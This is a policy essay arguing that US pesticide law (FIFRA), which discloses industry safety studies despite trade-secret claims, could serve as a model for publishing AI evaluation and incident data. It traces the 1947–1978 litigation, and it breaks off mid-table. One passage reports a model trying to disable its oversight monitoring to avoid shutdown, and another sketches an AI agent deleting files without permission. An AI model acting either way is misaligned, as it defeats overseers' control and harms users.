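# Public Disclosure of AI Safety Test Data Despite Trade Secret Claims: The Pesticide Law Model

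## The conflict between safety data and trade secrets

Before a company may sell a pesticide in the United States, it must give the federal government studies of the product's effects on people, wildlife, soil and water. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), first passed in 1947, governs those studies. Since 1978, it has let the public obtain them even when the company that paid for them considers them trade secrets. It also lets competitors rely on them, on terms that usually include payment, to get similar products approved. Companies that build advanced AI models test their products for danger too and record what goes wrong, but much of that material never leaves the company. Whether a similar law could make it public depends on how the pesticide law works and how closely AI tests resemble toxicity studies.

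In both the pesticide and AI industries, the company that profits from a risky product also produces most of the evidence about its risks. *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data* (Safir and Davis, 1982) describes manufacturers' own data as the primary source the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to decide whether a pesticide will do unreasonable harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, similarly finds that the leading AI laboratories hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. The parallel is not exact, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. The California report argues that outsiders find problems a developer's own staff miss, although companies' terms of service often forbid such testing. But an outsider cannot test a model before release unless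 the developer agrees, and cannot reconstruct an incident that only the developer logged.

### How a safety study can be a trade secret

In American law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, such as using passwords and confidentiality agreements, and that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and cannot easily find it out. According to *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025), the federal statute of 2016 and the uniform act in force in every state except New York largely share this definition, and any advantage that is more than trivial counts as commercial value. Almost any kind of scientific or technical information can qualify. People are liable only if they got the information by improper means or broke a confidence, so a rival may work out the same thing independently or take a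 product apart to see how it works.

A study of whether a weedkiller gives rats tumours can pass both tests for a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the leading case on pesticide data, the Supreme Court recounted the trial court's findings about Monsanto. The company had spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted under FIFRA, and it kept the data under strict security. After its products were on the market, it continued to use the data to develop further products and find new uses for the old ones. Its competitors would have found the data valuable too. The trial court concluded that much of the material contained or related to trade secrets.

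Some of the data's value is scientific. Safir and Davis report that manufacturers feared rivals would learn a company's research directions and techniques from its studies. But a good part of the value comes from regulation, because a rival will pay for a rat study that it needs before it can sell its product.

Neither test depends on what the information shows. A company's claim to a study is equally valid whether or not the study reveals a danger, and the company may have a stronger motive to press the claim if it does. Buccafusco and colleagues call this an information paradox, because someone has to disclose and examine a secret to learn whether it hides a harm, and by then it is no longer secret. Showing the data to a regulator in confidence only partly solves the problem, since agencies often lack the resources to analyse what they hold. One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller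 that left the market after causing heart attacks and strokes. Its maker, Merck, had given the Food and Drug Administration data signalling the risk several years before, but trade secrecy kept independent researchers from seeing them, which may have contributed to tens of thousands of deaths. The public learned of the link only through litigation.

In the mid-1970s, federal investigators found fraudulent research at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the largest private pesticide testing laboratory in the country. Safir and Davis quote a 1982 joint statement in which a labour federation and an environmental group counted about 200 pesticides still in use that EPA had registered based on the laboratory's studies. Outsiders still could not obtain the studies to check them.

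Secrecy can serve a purpose even when companies have nothing to hide. If rivals can use a study for free, fewer companies will pay for studies, or for the new products that need them. Buccafusco and colleagues accept this, and concede that disclosure could leave society worse off if the data turn out to be innocuous. The law professors Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro weighed the same trade-off in a 1980 article. According to *Trade Secrets and Disclosure* (1980), a summary of that article in *Regulation*, then a magazine of the American Enterprise Institute, they thought disclosure would let outside scientists check the agency's judgement and spare companies from repeating one another's tests. Between full disclosure and none, they favoured full disclosure. They argued that patents and imperfect markets already gave manufacturers a good deal of protection, and that the industry, which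 alone had the relevant figures, had not shown that its profits were too thin to bear the loss of secrecy. But they did not think the choice was necessary, because a law can protect the incentive to do research without hiding the results.

### What a registration is, and who pays for the studies

FIFRA protects that incentive by controlling registration, the federal licence a pesticide needs before anyone may distribute, sell or use it. A company that holds a registration is a registrant. EPA's *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration* lists the subjects an applicant may have to cover, including what the product contains, whether it works, how toxic it is to humans and other species, how much of it reaches farm workers, where it goes in soil and water, and how much stays on food. The applicant must support the registration and, EPA explains, can do so by submitting studies or citing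 them.

The applicant also pays for new studies. EPA (2026) estimates that a basic test of whether a swallowed dose poisons rats costs $5,700, a cancer study in rats and mice $2,300,400, and groundwater monitoring $2,178,000. According to EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration*, the agency obtained these figures from independent laboratories and adjusts them for inflation each year, though the price of any particular study may differ. No product needs every test on the list, but an archived EPA estimate put the average total for a conventional pesticide used on food or feed crops grown on land at about $9.9 million.

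Testing is only part of the cost of developing a pesticide. The trial court in the Monsanto case found that a company typically spent $5 million to $15 million a year for several years to develop a promising pesticide, and that it might wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company screened and tested 20,000 other chemicals for each active ingredient it brought to market. A competitor that could avoid this work and also use the safety studies would have a large advantage over the company that had paid for them.

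### Reading the data and using the data

Congress therefore had to decide whether the public could read the studies in EPA's files and whether a competitor could use them to get its own registration.

FIFRA treats reading a study and using it to support an application as separate matters. A company applying to register a product chemically similar to one already on sale can cite the earlier company's cancer study without ever seeing it, because EPA consults its own copy. This is called data citation. A toxicologist or a competitor can also read a study that EPA refuses to count towards anybody else's application. Section 10 covers reading and, according to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, opens safety and efficacy data on registered pesticides to the public with three exclusions. Section 3 covers use. It provides periods of exclusive use, when nobody may cite a company's data without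 its permission, and data compensation, the payment that a citing company owes to the one that submitted the study.

Safir and Davis describe a case in which a trial court issued an injunction against both use and disclosure, and the appeals court faulted the trial court for treating the two alike.

A legislature can let everyone read a study and still make competitors pay to rely on it, which is roughly what Congress did for pesticides. This arrangement is weakest outside the country. EPA can refuse to credit a borrowed study, but a foreign regulator might accept it, and American manufacturers feared that rivals would use published data to register pesticides abroad. Charging for use works only where someone controls that use. If a product needs no licence, there is no approval to withhold from a rival that uses the data without paying, and the harm to the company that funded the data depends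 on what the rival can learn by reading them.

### Evaluation data and incident data

The AI counterpart of a toxicity study is evaluation data, meaning the methods, results and records of tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI's published report on o1, a model from 2024. Testers led the model to believe that its operators were monitoring it and would shut it down if it acted on its goal, and in 5 percent of cases it attempted to deactivate the monitoring. The full evaluation data would include that percentage along with the instructions the testers gave, the number of runs, the transcripts, and any other tests the company ran but chose not to report.

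Incident data are records of harm, near misses, security breaches or loss of control involving a model. An entry might record that a customer's AI agent deleted files without permission, along with the model version, the safeguard that failed and the change the developer made afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that aviation and public health already have similar reporting systems.

Trade secret claims can cover both test procedures and results. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, observes that trade secret law protects procedures, methods and techniques, and imagines a developer with a new, very efficient testing method that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. Under the state bills Hattingh was examining, that developer could redact the whole procedure before publishing the document. A result alone may also qualify if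 it shows that the company has reached a capability worth hiding from rivals. Incident data could qualify too, though they seem a harder fit because a record of failure seems less useful to a competitor. Hattingh counts knowledge of what does not work among an AI company's possible secrets, and a detailed account of a failed safeguard is knowledge of that kind.

Different groups want safety data for different reasons, and one document would not satisfy them all. Researchers need the methods, because a score means little to them unless they know how the testers got it. A hospital considering buying access to a model wants to know how often the model fails and at what, and an insurer asked to cover the hospital needs some history of losses to set a premium. Legislators deciding whether to require more precautions need to know whether developers' existing ones are good enough. Bommasani and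 colleagues would often prefer publication to a confidential report to government because, they argue, citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm.

Disclosure to rival developers is awkward because the same page may both benefit the public and allow free-riding (a gain from data the rivals did not pay to produce). Reading about another company's incident can help rivals avoid the same accident, which is the public benefit. They free-ride when they use the company's test method and save the expense of inventing their own, which is the kind of gain that worried pesticide makers.

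### The proposal

The idea to be tested is a statute that would make AI safety data public even where they are trade secrets. On the pesticide model it would have four parts:

- a disclosure rule, defining the evaluation data and incident data that anyone may obtain;
- exclusions for information whose release would cost the developer a good deal and tell the public little about safety, as FIFRA generally excludes manufacturing processes;
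- compensation, so that a competitor who relies on a developer's data pays towards their cost;
- a constitutional footing. The Supreme Court held in the Monsanto case that the Takings Clause, the part of the Fifth Amendment that forbids government to take private property for public use without just compensation, protects trade secrets that state law treats as property.

The pesticide model is an analogy, not a bill before a legislature. It would go further than the four state bills that Hattingh reviewed in September 2025, all of which let developers redact trade secrets. Hattingh also mentions a federal AI liability bill that comes close to the model in one respect. To qualify for the bill's safe harbour, which protects against liability, a developer would have to make a public disclosure and could redact trade secrets only if they were "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence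 product". As with pesticide registration, the developer would disclose information in exchange for a legal advantage, but a developer who did not want that advantage could keep its secrets.

Bommasani and colleagues have already listed pesticide regulation among the successes that AI policy might learn from. They admire its toxicity studies, its flexible licensing and its mixture of fines and practical support, but they do not discuss the disclosure rule. They also warn that a government can confine pesticides within a territory in a way that it cannot confine computing technology. The trouble American manufacturers foresaw with foreign registrations could therefore be much worse for AI developers.

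## How pesticide safety data became public, 1947 to 1978

The first version of FIFRA, passed in 1947, had no rule about public access to safety data. The Secretary of Agriculture, who then ran the registration system, could ask an applicant for a full description of its tests and their results. The Act prohibited people from revealing product formulas, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania noted in *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), but it did not prohibit them from revealing test results. The department could have published the results but chose not to. Safir and Davis trace its confidentiality regulations to 1949, when it closed registration data to everyone outside the department.

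From 1947 to 1972, competitors could benefit from safety studies that the public could not read. When a second company applied to sell a chemical already on the market, officials consulted the first company's studies and charged the newcomer nothing. EPA continued this practice after it took over registration in 1970. *Chevron Chemical Company, Appellant, v. Douglas M. Costle* (1981), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit that reviews this history in detail, found no federal statute before 1972 that gave a company the right to stop the practice.

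### The 1972 compromise and its 1975 repair

Congress rewrote FIFRA in 1972, amid growing public concern about pesticides, and demanded more test data from manufacturers, who wanted protection in return. The House passed a bill that would have indefinitely barred EPA from considering one company's data in support of another's application without the first company's permission. W. R. Poage, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, said the bill would keep one company from pirating another's research. Representative Kastenmeier objected that a manufacturer could use it to keep competitors out even after its patent had expired. Representative Abzug complained that the industry would decide which of its toxicity data stayed secret.

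The Senate voted 71 to 0 for a bill that would have opened test data to the public before EPA ruled on a registration and let EPA release trade secrets to protect public health. Negotiators from the House and Senate then removed both provisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed these debates in *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (1978) and remarked that nobody in the Senate seemed to have faced the contradiction between protecting companies' data and disclosing it.

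The Act kept this contradiction. EPA had to publish the data behind a registration within 30 days of granting it, but could not release anything that in its judgement contained or related to "trade secrets". A competitor could cite another company's data if it offered reasonable compensation, but not if the data were trade secrets. The Act did not define the term, and a company that could apply it to a study could keep toxicologists from reading the study and competitors from citing it.

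The 1972 Act also left unclear whether the new rights covered studies already in the files. In 1975 the Senate wanted compensation only for data submitted after the Act, while a House committee wanted it for new registrations regardless of the data's age. They compromised on a cut-off date of 1 January 1970. EPA could then use older studies to support a competitor's application without payment, even if the studies were trade secrets. But the California court pointed out that the cut-off applied only to the use of data, so EPA still could not disclose older trade secret studies to the public.

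### Two readings of "trade secret"

In March 1976 EPA decided that test data were confidential only if they revealed a formula, a manufacturing or quality control process, or the contents of an application it had not yet approved. Its lawyers argued from the structure of the Act that if valuable test data counted as trade secrets, the compensation scheme would cover little, since hardly anyone would pay for data that were neither valuable nor secret. They also argued that the duty to publish would mean little if it excluded toxicity studies.

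Manufacturers relied on the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, a standard summary of American common law, which defined a trade secret as any formula, device or "compilation of information" that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *FIFRA Amendments* (1977), many companies marked all their test data as trade secrets.

Starting in June 1976, EPA sent companies notices of records that it would publish on the thirty-first day unless the companies went to court. Many of the notices to Mobay, a large pesticide developer, arrived without the list of records. An official had written "please consider the entire petition" on others, apparently meaning a submission of several volumes. Companies sued the head of EPA, who by 1977 was Douglas Costle.

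Chevron asked the California court to review the data EPA proposed to release on four products, including the fungicide captan, and declare which were trade secrets. EPA asked for judgement without a trial, arguing that the Act left test data open to disclosure. In January 1978 the court rejected EPA's reading. Both the publication rule and the compensation rule exempted trade secrets, and the court reasoned that the exemption would be pointless if test data could never qualify. The legislative history supported this, because the negotiators had dropped the Senate's more liberal disclosure provisions. EPA worried that protecting test data would leave the compensation scheme with nothing to cover, but the court thought that some expensive tests might turn out not to be secret, and competitors could still pay to cite those.

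The court also rejected EPA's second argument, that publication would do Chevron little harm because any competitor who used the data would have to pay. Compensation covered a share of the cost of the tests but not the loss of a competitive advantage, and a competitor registering abroad might pay nothing. But the court refused to sort the data itself, because Congress had given that job to EPA. It sent the matter back and told the agency to consider what the data had cost, what they were worth, how widely known they were and how carefully Chevron had guarded them. EPA protested that it could not examine so much paper line by line. The judge suggested sorting the data into categories and said that publishing summaries might be enough.

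The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri decided *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1978) two months later. Mobay objected to 23 registrations that EPA had granted to other companies in 1973 and early 1974 by relying on Mobay's data without its permission or any offer to pay it. Mobay also asked the court to adopt the *Restatement* definition, declare which of Mobay's data met that definition, and stop EPA's notices.

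The court adopted the definition and told EPA to apply it case by case. It found EPA's policy arguments for disclosure "appealing" but said they should be made to Congress. It said EPA might still release data in many instances, for example where a test's methods were already widely known or where compensation would preserve the owner's advantage. The court was more hopeful about compensation than the California court had been, so the two still differed on how to measure competitive harm even though they shared a definition.

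The long trial also had not established which studies were trade secrets. Mobay's witnesses testified that all its data met the definition, but its lawyers then claimed only certain categories, without making clear what distinguished them. The judge admitted some confusion: he was sure that some of the data were trade secrets and some were not, but he could not tell which. He returned the question to EPA, halted the notices until the agency had exercised its judgement properly, and barred it from using Mobay's trade secret data from 1970 onwards to support anyone else's application without written permission. The 23 registrations violated the Act, but he let them stand until EPA reviewed those products again.

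### Why registrations stopped too

Neither court had found any study to be a trade secret, but both had ruled out the blanket policy that would have let EPA publish quickly. The agency was responsible for some 40,000 products. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (1987), filed with the Supreme Court, stated that the litigation over trade secrets had effectively prevented EPA from disclosing safety data or using them to register other products.

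To get round this obstacle, a newcomer could repeat the tests at its own expense or ask the original company for permission, which that company had good reason to refuse. Even data that were not secret were hard to use. The Missouri court held that a newcomer had to offer payment directly to the company that had submitted the data. A trade association of pesticide formulators, who mix purchased ingredients into finished products, replied that EPA had no central index showing which company that was. The judge acknowledged the "Catch 22" but said that he could not order EPA to build an index.

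According to the Third Circuit, the registration of new pesticides "simply ground to a halt", and established companies were as protected from newcomers as if they had held strong patents. The court blamed the combination of the trade secret exception and EPA's duty to set compensation, because companies could challenge both kinds of decision in court. Its sources include complaints made to Congress in 1977, so the two rulings of early 1978 prolonged a standstill that had already begun. Costle told a Senate committee in April 1977 that the major firms had found a way to get the exclusive use Congress had refused them in 1972, by making very broad secrecy claims and keeping EPA in litigation.

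The undefined term was only one of the causes. In December 1976 a Senate subcommittee accused EPA of misplacing data, assigning reviews to people without the expertise, and registering pesticides on the basis of incomplete or erroneous tests. It also recommended making the data public so that outsiders could criticise EPA's decisions, which suggests that secrecy had helped hide these problems. The 1977 Environmental Law Reporter article supported the amendments then before Congress but expressed doubt that new wording would fix the agency.

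### The deal of 1978

EPA asked Congress to remove the trade secret exception from the compensation rule, so that a competitor could cite any study if it paid. The Justice Department agreed. It thought only truly secret information about manufacturing processes should routinely count as a trade secret, and it warned that exclusive use would work like an extended patent. The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, which represented the large manufacturers, instead wanted ten years of exclusive use for all registration data. It offered to give the public summaries and to let technically qualified people inspect the originals but not copy them.

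The Senate largely followed the government. Its bill removed the exception, rejected exclusive use and required compensation for seven years after registration. The House bill gave manufacturers five years of exclusive use followed by five of compensation. The final Act merged the two bills and lengthened both periods. Manufacturers received ten years of exclusive use, starting at registration, for data supporting a new active ingredient. For data submitted after 1969, they were entitled to compensation for 15 years from submission, with an arbitrator to settle disputes over the amount.

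In return, the large manufacturers could no longer block a competitor by calling a study secret, and anyone could cite the study without paying once the protected periods ended. Follow-on producers, the companies selling chemicals that others had developed, also kept free use of everything submitted before 1970. They could now get to market faster too, because EPA could conditionally register a product much like an existing one before it had all the required data, if the product would not significantly add to the risk. President Carter (1978), in *Federal Pesticide Act of 1978 Statement on Signing S. 1678 Into Law*, said that EPA had sought and supported most of the important changes.

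In the deal, the public got the disclosure rule in section 10. Congress kept the general ban on releasing trade secrets and made safety data an exception to it, rather than declaring that safety tests were not trade secrets. The Missouri court had anticipated this distinction in a footnote, observing that the pending bills might show a wish to disclose test data but did not show that the data were not secret. Section 10 also protected manufacturers by barring EPA from knowingly giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide producers.

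### Mobay returns to court

After 1978, manufacturers could hardly argue that Congress had meant to keep safety data secret, so they argued that the Constitution did not allow Congress to make the data public. The first results were mixed. A federal court in New York temporarily blocked disclosure in July 1979, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Costle* (1980). Meanwhile, Mobay brought a broad challenge to the new Act in Pennsylvania, contesting both the use and the disclosure of its data.

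Mobay lost in June 1981, when the Western District of Pennsylvania called its complaints understandable but held that Congress could require disclosure to protect the public. The judge relied partly on old Supreme Court decisions that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without telling buyers what they are. Those cases concerned labels giving the percentages of ingredients in syrup and fertiliser, which reveal much less than a company's toxicology files. He also cited a newer appeals court ruling that upheld the release of information submitted by nuclear companies. Mobay warned that its foreign competitors would get the data through third parties. The judge accepted that penalties after a leak would be little consolation, but he thought advance notice and a chance to sue were the best protection a disclosure law could offer.

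Mobay appealed, complaining that Congress had made its private data public and left it with only the same access as everyone else. The Third Circuit upheld the disclosure rule, though the Supreme Court later held that releasing some trade secret data submitted between 1972 and 1978 might require compensation. Even so, Safir and Davis found in 1982 that EPA had barely begun to release the studies. Injunctions and agreements in the pending lawsuits had blocked the release of much of the data, and the agency's new leadership was not pressing for disclosure.

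The lawsuits of 1972 to 1978 were largely about the meaning of "trade secrets", which the law had left undefined, but a definition alone would not have prevented them. The courts supplied one, and applying it still required someone to work out what each study was worth and who already knew its contents. Congress ended that particular argument by listing the kinds of information the public could have, so a company could no longer withhold a toxicity study by proving it was secret. An AI statute that promised the public evaluation data "except trade secrets" would need a similar list as well as a definition, or developers could bring the same kind of cases that Chevron and Mobay brought.

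## What pesticide law releases and what it holds back

Under section 10(a) of FIFRA, a company that sends data to EPA may mark the parts it considers trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Section 10(b) generally bans publishing such information. Congress kept that ban in 1978 but added an exception, section 10(d), which makes certain listed types of information available to the public even if the company has marked them.

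### The list and its exclusions

The current text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, covers the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide, its separate ingredients, its impurities or the substances it breaks down into. It also covers any information about the pesticide's effects on any organism or its behaviour in the environment, so it includes reports of poisoned bees as well as laboratory studies.

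Section 10(d) does not open information that would disclose:

- manufacturing or quality control processes;
- the details of methods for testing, detecting or measuring the quantity of a deliberately added inert ingredient;
- the identity or percentage of such an ingredient.

An inert ingredient is anything in the product, such as a solvent, that is not there to kill or repel the pest. It can still be harmful. Since the label already names the active ingredient, a rival may most want to know the inert ones, and a method for detecting them would help the rival identify them. The exclusions therefore protect the formula and leave the test results open. The law releases toxicity studies of inert ingredients but not the ingredients' names, so a reader could learn that an ingredient harmed the rats without learning which one.

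EPA can withhold information that falls within an exclusion only if section 10(b) also covers it, which means that the information must actually be confidential.

EPA can also release the excluded information if the head of the agency first determines that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The company gets 30 days' notice, which EPA may cut to as few as ten if the risk to public health is imminent and substantial. During that time, the company can ask a court to block or limit the release, and the court may do so to the extent that the release is not needed to protect against such a risk. Congress originally told the courts to hear these cases quickly, but it removed that instruction in 1984.

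EPA's registration manual describes disclosures of otherwise protected information as rare. The regulation in J. J. Keller's *Special rules governing certain information* (2024) provides a more direct route for poisonings, under which EPA may give confidential information to doctors, vets, hospitals and others who need it to treat a patient or prevent imminent harm.

### When the right begins

Section 10(d) applies only to a "registered or previously registered" pesticide. Under eCFR's *Confidential data*, a federal regulation, a pesticide qualifies if its active ingredient is, or has ever been, in a registered product. Studies of a new weedkiller made from an old chemical can therefore be public before the weedkiller goes on sale, and studies can remain public after a registration is cancelled. But studies of an entirely new chemical stay confidential until EPA approves it. If the company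 withdraws its application, section 10(d) does not make them public.

The Department of Justice defended this limit in 1987 against Paul Merrell, who had sued to cancel the registrations of seven herbicides that a local road department planned to spread near his wife's farm. The appeals court had already ruled against him. Merrell argued that EPA should have followed the general federal procedures for environmental review, which give the public a larger role. The Justice Department replied that Congress had deliberately kept the data from the public until after registration.

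The public can thus use the studies to challenge an existing approval but not to oppose a new chemical's first approval. A 1987 House bill would have let people read the data before registration, provided the data stayed in an EPA or state office (Nemajovsky 1989, *Pesticides*). The Act still withholds the data until registration. An AI statute without a licensing system would need another event, such as a model's release, to trigger the right of access. If release were the trigger, test data for a model that the developer decided not to release could stay secret.

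### Notice, lawsuits and penalties

Under section 10(c), EPA must notify a company by certified mail before releasing information that the company believes section 10(b) protects, and then wait 30 days. During that time, the company may ask a federal court to declare the information protected. According to J. J. Keller, EPA's General Counsel makes the agency's final decision on the claim. To stop the release on the thirty-first day, the company must sue and seek a preliminary injunction, which would keep the data confidential while the case continues.

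In the 1970s companies could delay the release of almost everything by marking it confidential. A company must now either sign a statement that it claims nothing as confidential, or move the confidential passages to a separate attachment and label any that fall under one of the three exclusions. EPA ignores any other marking. For safety data submitted since 4 May 1988, EPA can release anything not labelled this way without sending another notice. EPA has also issued a class determination, a single ruling for a category of documents, that safety and efficacy information outside the exclusions is not confidential. These rules spare the agency much of the page-by-page sorting that the courts required in 1978.

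An official who wilfully releases protected material, knowing that section 10(b) forbids it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same penalty applies to former officials and to contractors who see confidential data while working for EPA. Section 10 sets no penalty for wrongly withholding a safety study, so an official who is unsure whether a page is protected has a reason to withhold it.

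The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn in their work unless a law authorises the disclosure. Section 10(f) of FIFRA exempts information obtained under FIFRA from this Act. A company therefore cannot use the Act to block the release of a toxicity study, and officials need only check FIFRA's own rules to know which disclosures are crimes. Companies can still bring civil claims for wrongful disclosure.

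### The bar on foreign producers

Unless the company that submitted the data consents, Section 10(g) bars EPA from knowingly giving them to an employee or agent of any business that makes, sells or distributes pesticides outside the United States, or to anyone who intends to pass them to such a business. This includes American manufacturers that also sell abroad. Under EPA's registration manual, these businesses may see certain abstracted data or view the full data without copying them. There is also an exception for public proceedings on whether a pesticide does unreasonable harm.

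Congress added the bar to address manufacturers' fears about foreign registrations. EPA's *Disclosure of Reviews of Pesticide Test Data* (1985) quotes Congressman Fithian as saying that abroad "compensation would not have to be paid".

EPA enforces the bar by having people who request a study sign its *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (2026). They affirm that they do not work for such a business, are not requesting the data to deliver to one, and will not deliver the data to one deliberately or through negligence. Lying on the form is a federal crime. The agency records the readers' names and the organisations they represent, and must give this information to the company that submitted the data. EPA was already using the form in 1984, and it still refers to the agency's "interim procedures".

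The form also affects people outside the industry. In its October 1984 *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*, EPA took the view that signing while intending to publish an entire unpublished toxicity study would be unlawful, because a foreign producer could then use the study. Publishing brief excerpts, summaries and critiques was acceptable. EPA took no position on whether readers had further duties once they held the data, but warned that some manufacturers thought they did and might sue. It suggested that readers keep the studies in a secure place and consider getting legal advice before publishing them.

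Nemajovsky reports that both sides accepted the form in principle but disagreed about this restriction. Industry groups wanted it to let readers publish only brief excerpts or summaries, while public interest groups wanted readers to be able to publish as much as a meaningful evaluation required. In late 1985 the two sides agreed on many of the disclosure procedures, but Congress did not pass the resulting amendments.

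So EPA could give the same study to many people, but on the agency's reading, nobody who planned to post the whole study online could sign the form. EPA's own reviews of the studies are much easier to share. In 1985 the pesticide office told the agency's lawyers that it had an "imperative need to freely disclose our evaluations", and the lawyers agreed that anyone could have the reviews without signing the form. They reasoned that a foreign government that required data was unlikely to accept a review instead, and one that trusted EPA's opinion could check whether EPA had registered the product. A review must not reproduce a complete study or reveal anything covered by the three exclusions. According to eCFR, the current regulation applies a similar test to other documents.

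If section 10(g) were copied into an AI law, it would bar nearly every large developer from seeing the test data, because they sell access to their models in many countries. Under EPA's reading, it would also keep researchers from posting a full evaluation online, where other researchers could check it.

### One rat study, from laboratory to reader

Suppose a company develops an insecticide from a new chemical and pays for a cancer study in rats. The laboratory's report describes the doses, the animals and the tumours, and one appendix explains how an impurity forms in the company's factory. The company moves the appendix to a confidential attachment, labels it as a manufacturing process and leaves a cross-reference in the main report. A signed confidentiality statement goes on page 2 and a statement about laboratory standards on page 3. For certain toxicology studies, page 4 must also state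 whether the results reach levels that EPA treats as a sign of possible harm. EPA checks the format, gives the study a Master Record Identification number and stores it in an archive.

Section 10(d) gives outsiders no right to the study while the application is pending. After EPA registers the insecticide, it has 30 days to make the data behind its decision available on request, under the regulation in FindLaw's *Availability of material in support of registration*. A toxicologist requests the study under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on access to federal records. FOIA lets agencies withhold trade secrets, but EPA cannot rely on business confidentiality where another statute specifically requires disclosure, as section 10(d) does.

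EPA's *Guide for FOIA Requests for Pesticide Information* advises her to give details such as the chemical's name and the study number. The pesticide office assigns a caseworker, who is supposed to send a first decision within 20 working days. She signs the affirmation and receives the report without the attachment, and EPA tells the company who she is.

If she also asks for the appendix, EPA will refuse at first. According to EPA's *Limitations on Disclosing Pesticide Information*, the agency then gives the company 15 working days to justify its claim that the appendix is confidential. If the company does not defend the claim, EPA releases the appendix; otherwise the agency's lawyers decide, and an appendix about a factory process would probably stay secret. She can publish a critique of the study with short quotations, but other toxicologists who doubt her reading must request the study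 themselves to check it.

### Incidents after registration

After a company registers a pesticide, section 6(a)(2) still requires it to tell EPA of any further facts it learns about the pesticide's unreasonable adverse effects. The detailed rules, in eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, cover both studies and incidents.

A company has 30 days to report a toxicity study that shows, for example, an effect in a new organ or at a lower dose than in earlier studies. It must report evidence that exposure may be linked to illness in people, even if it considers the link insignificant. If it stops a test early, it must report that it stopped and why. The rules also cover unfinished studies in which serious harm has already appeared. Without provisions like these, a company could choose which bad results to report.

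The company must report an incident if it knows or has been told that a person or animal may have been exposed to a pesticide and suffered a toxic effect, and if it can find out where this happened, which product was involved and whom to contact. It must report even without proof that its product caused the harm. There are exceptions, such as minor skin irritation that the label of a household product warns about.

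A report's deadline and required detail depend on the severity of the harm. A company must report an alleged human death within 15 days. It may collect cases of serious or moderate human illness for 30 days and has another 30 days to send them. For minor symptoms, it may collect cases for 90 days and has another 60 to send only a count for each product. These counts also include unspecified symptoms and alleged chronic effects that may appear in the future, so some of the harms that would take longest to recognise are recorded in the least detail. Similarly, the death of five birds of prey requires an individual report, but the threshold for most songbirds is 50.

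For decades, EPA generally released incident information only in response to FOIA requests or as summaries in its periodic reviews of pesticides. Reporters could get the records if they knew to ask, and Investigate Midwest, a news organisation, obtained the databases in 2021. In July 2023, EPA announced that it was posting ten years of incident data and would update them monthly (EPA, 2023). It left out older data because product labels might have changed since. That may be sensible for judging current products, but it makes long trends harder to see.

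According to EPA's *About the Incident Data System (IDS)*, individual records include the date, place, product, active ingredient, severity and a short description, with personal details removed by EPA. Records that companies submit as counts include only the product and severity. Other sources include state agencies, poison centres and members of the public. EPA has "limited confidence" in the accuracy of the data and does not routinely check whether the pesticide caused the harm. Several people may report the same incident, and updates appear as separate entries.

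The database therefore cannot show how dangerous a product is compared with its rivals. A widely used product will have more reports than an obscure one, and calculating a rate requires sales or use figures, which companies can often keep confidential. EPA is allowed, but not required, to disclose confidential sales figures in a public proceeding on a pesticide's harms if it decides that the public interest requires it. The records are still useful for looking for patterns. Sass and Raichel (2024) used them to study human poisonings from neonicotinoids, the most widely used class of insecticides in the world.

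EPA publishes unverified incident reports with a warning, and evaluates them itself before using them in a decision. An AI incident register would also have to choose between publishing unverified reports and waiting until someone had investigated them.

### How well the right works

Companies tried to narrow the public's right to see safety data almost as soon as they lost their first court cases. Safir and Davis describe an industry proposal of the early 1980s to let people see the data only in a public reading room, with summaries in place of data that companies wanted to keep confidential. Eleven major producers petitioned EPA in October 1981 to adopt it without waiting for Congress. The proposal was supposed to be a compromise, but Congressman Brown said "we started at zero and went backwards". Unions and environmental groups objected that nobody could verify a company's claims from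 a summary. EPA's deputy head, John Hernandez, testified that limiting people to summaries "could lead to a destruction of public confidence in our decisions".

EPA's record was less impressive than that testimony. Nemajovsky cites some evidence that EPA imposed a moratorium on all public requests for pesticide data to protect the large manufacturers. He reports that the agency agreed to release the data, with the affirmation form, only after heavy criticism. The evidence for the moratorium comes from a press report, but it is consistent with how little data EPA had released by 1982.

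Today EPA publishes a good deal without being asked, mostly its own analysis. EPA's *Pesticide Information Resources* lists databases of its scientific reviews and of toxicity figures from the studies it has examined. EPA must review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years. eCFR lists what EPA may put in the public file for each review, including risk assessments, bibliographies and incident summaries, and the public has at least 60 days to comment. These documents show what EPA concluded and which studies it had, but a reader usually has to request the studies themselves.

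How long that takes is hard to establish. EPA's *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not separate pesticide requests from others. It does give figures for EPA headquarters, which includes the pesticide office:

| EPA headquarters, fiscal year 2025 | Simple requests | Complex requests |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 18 days | 91 days |
| Average response time | 65 days | 263 days |
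| Share taking more than 400 days | 3% | 25% |

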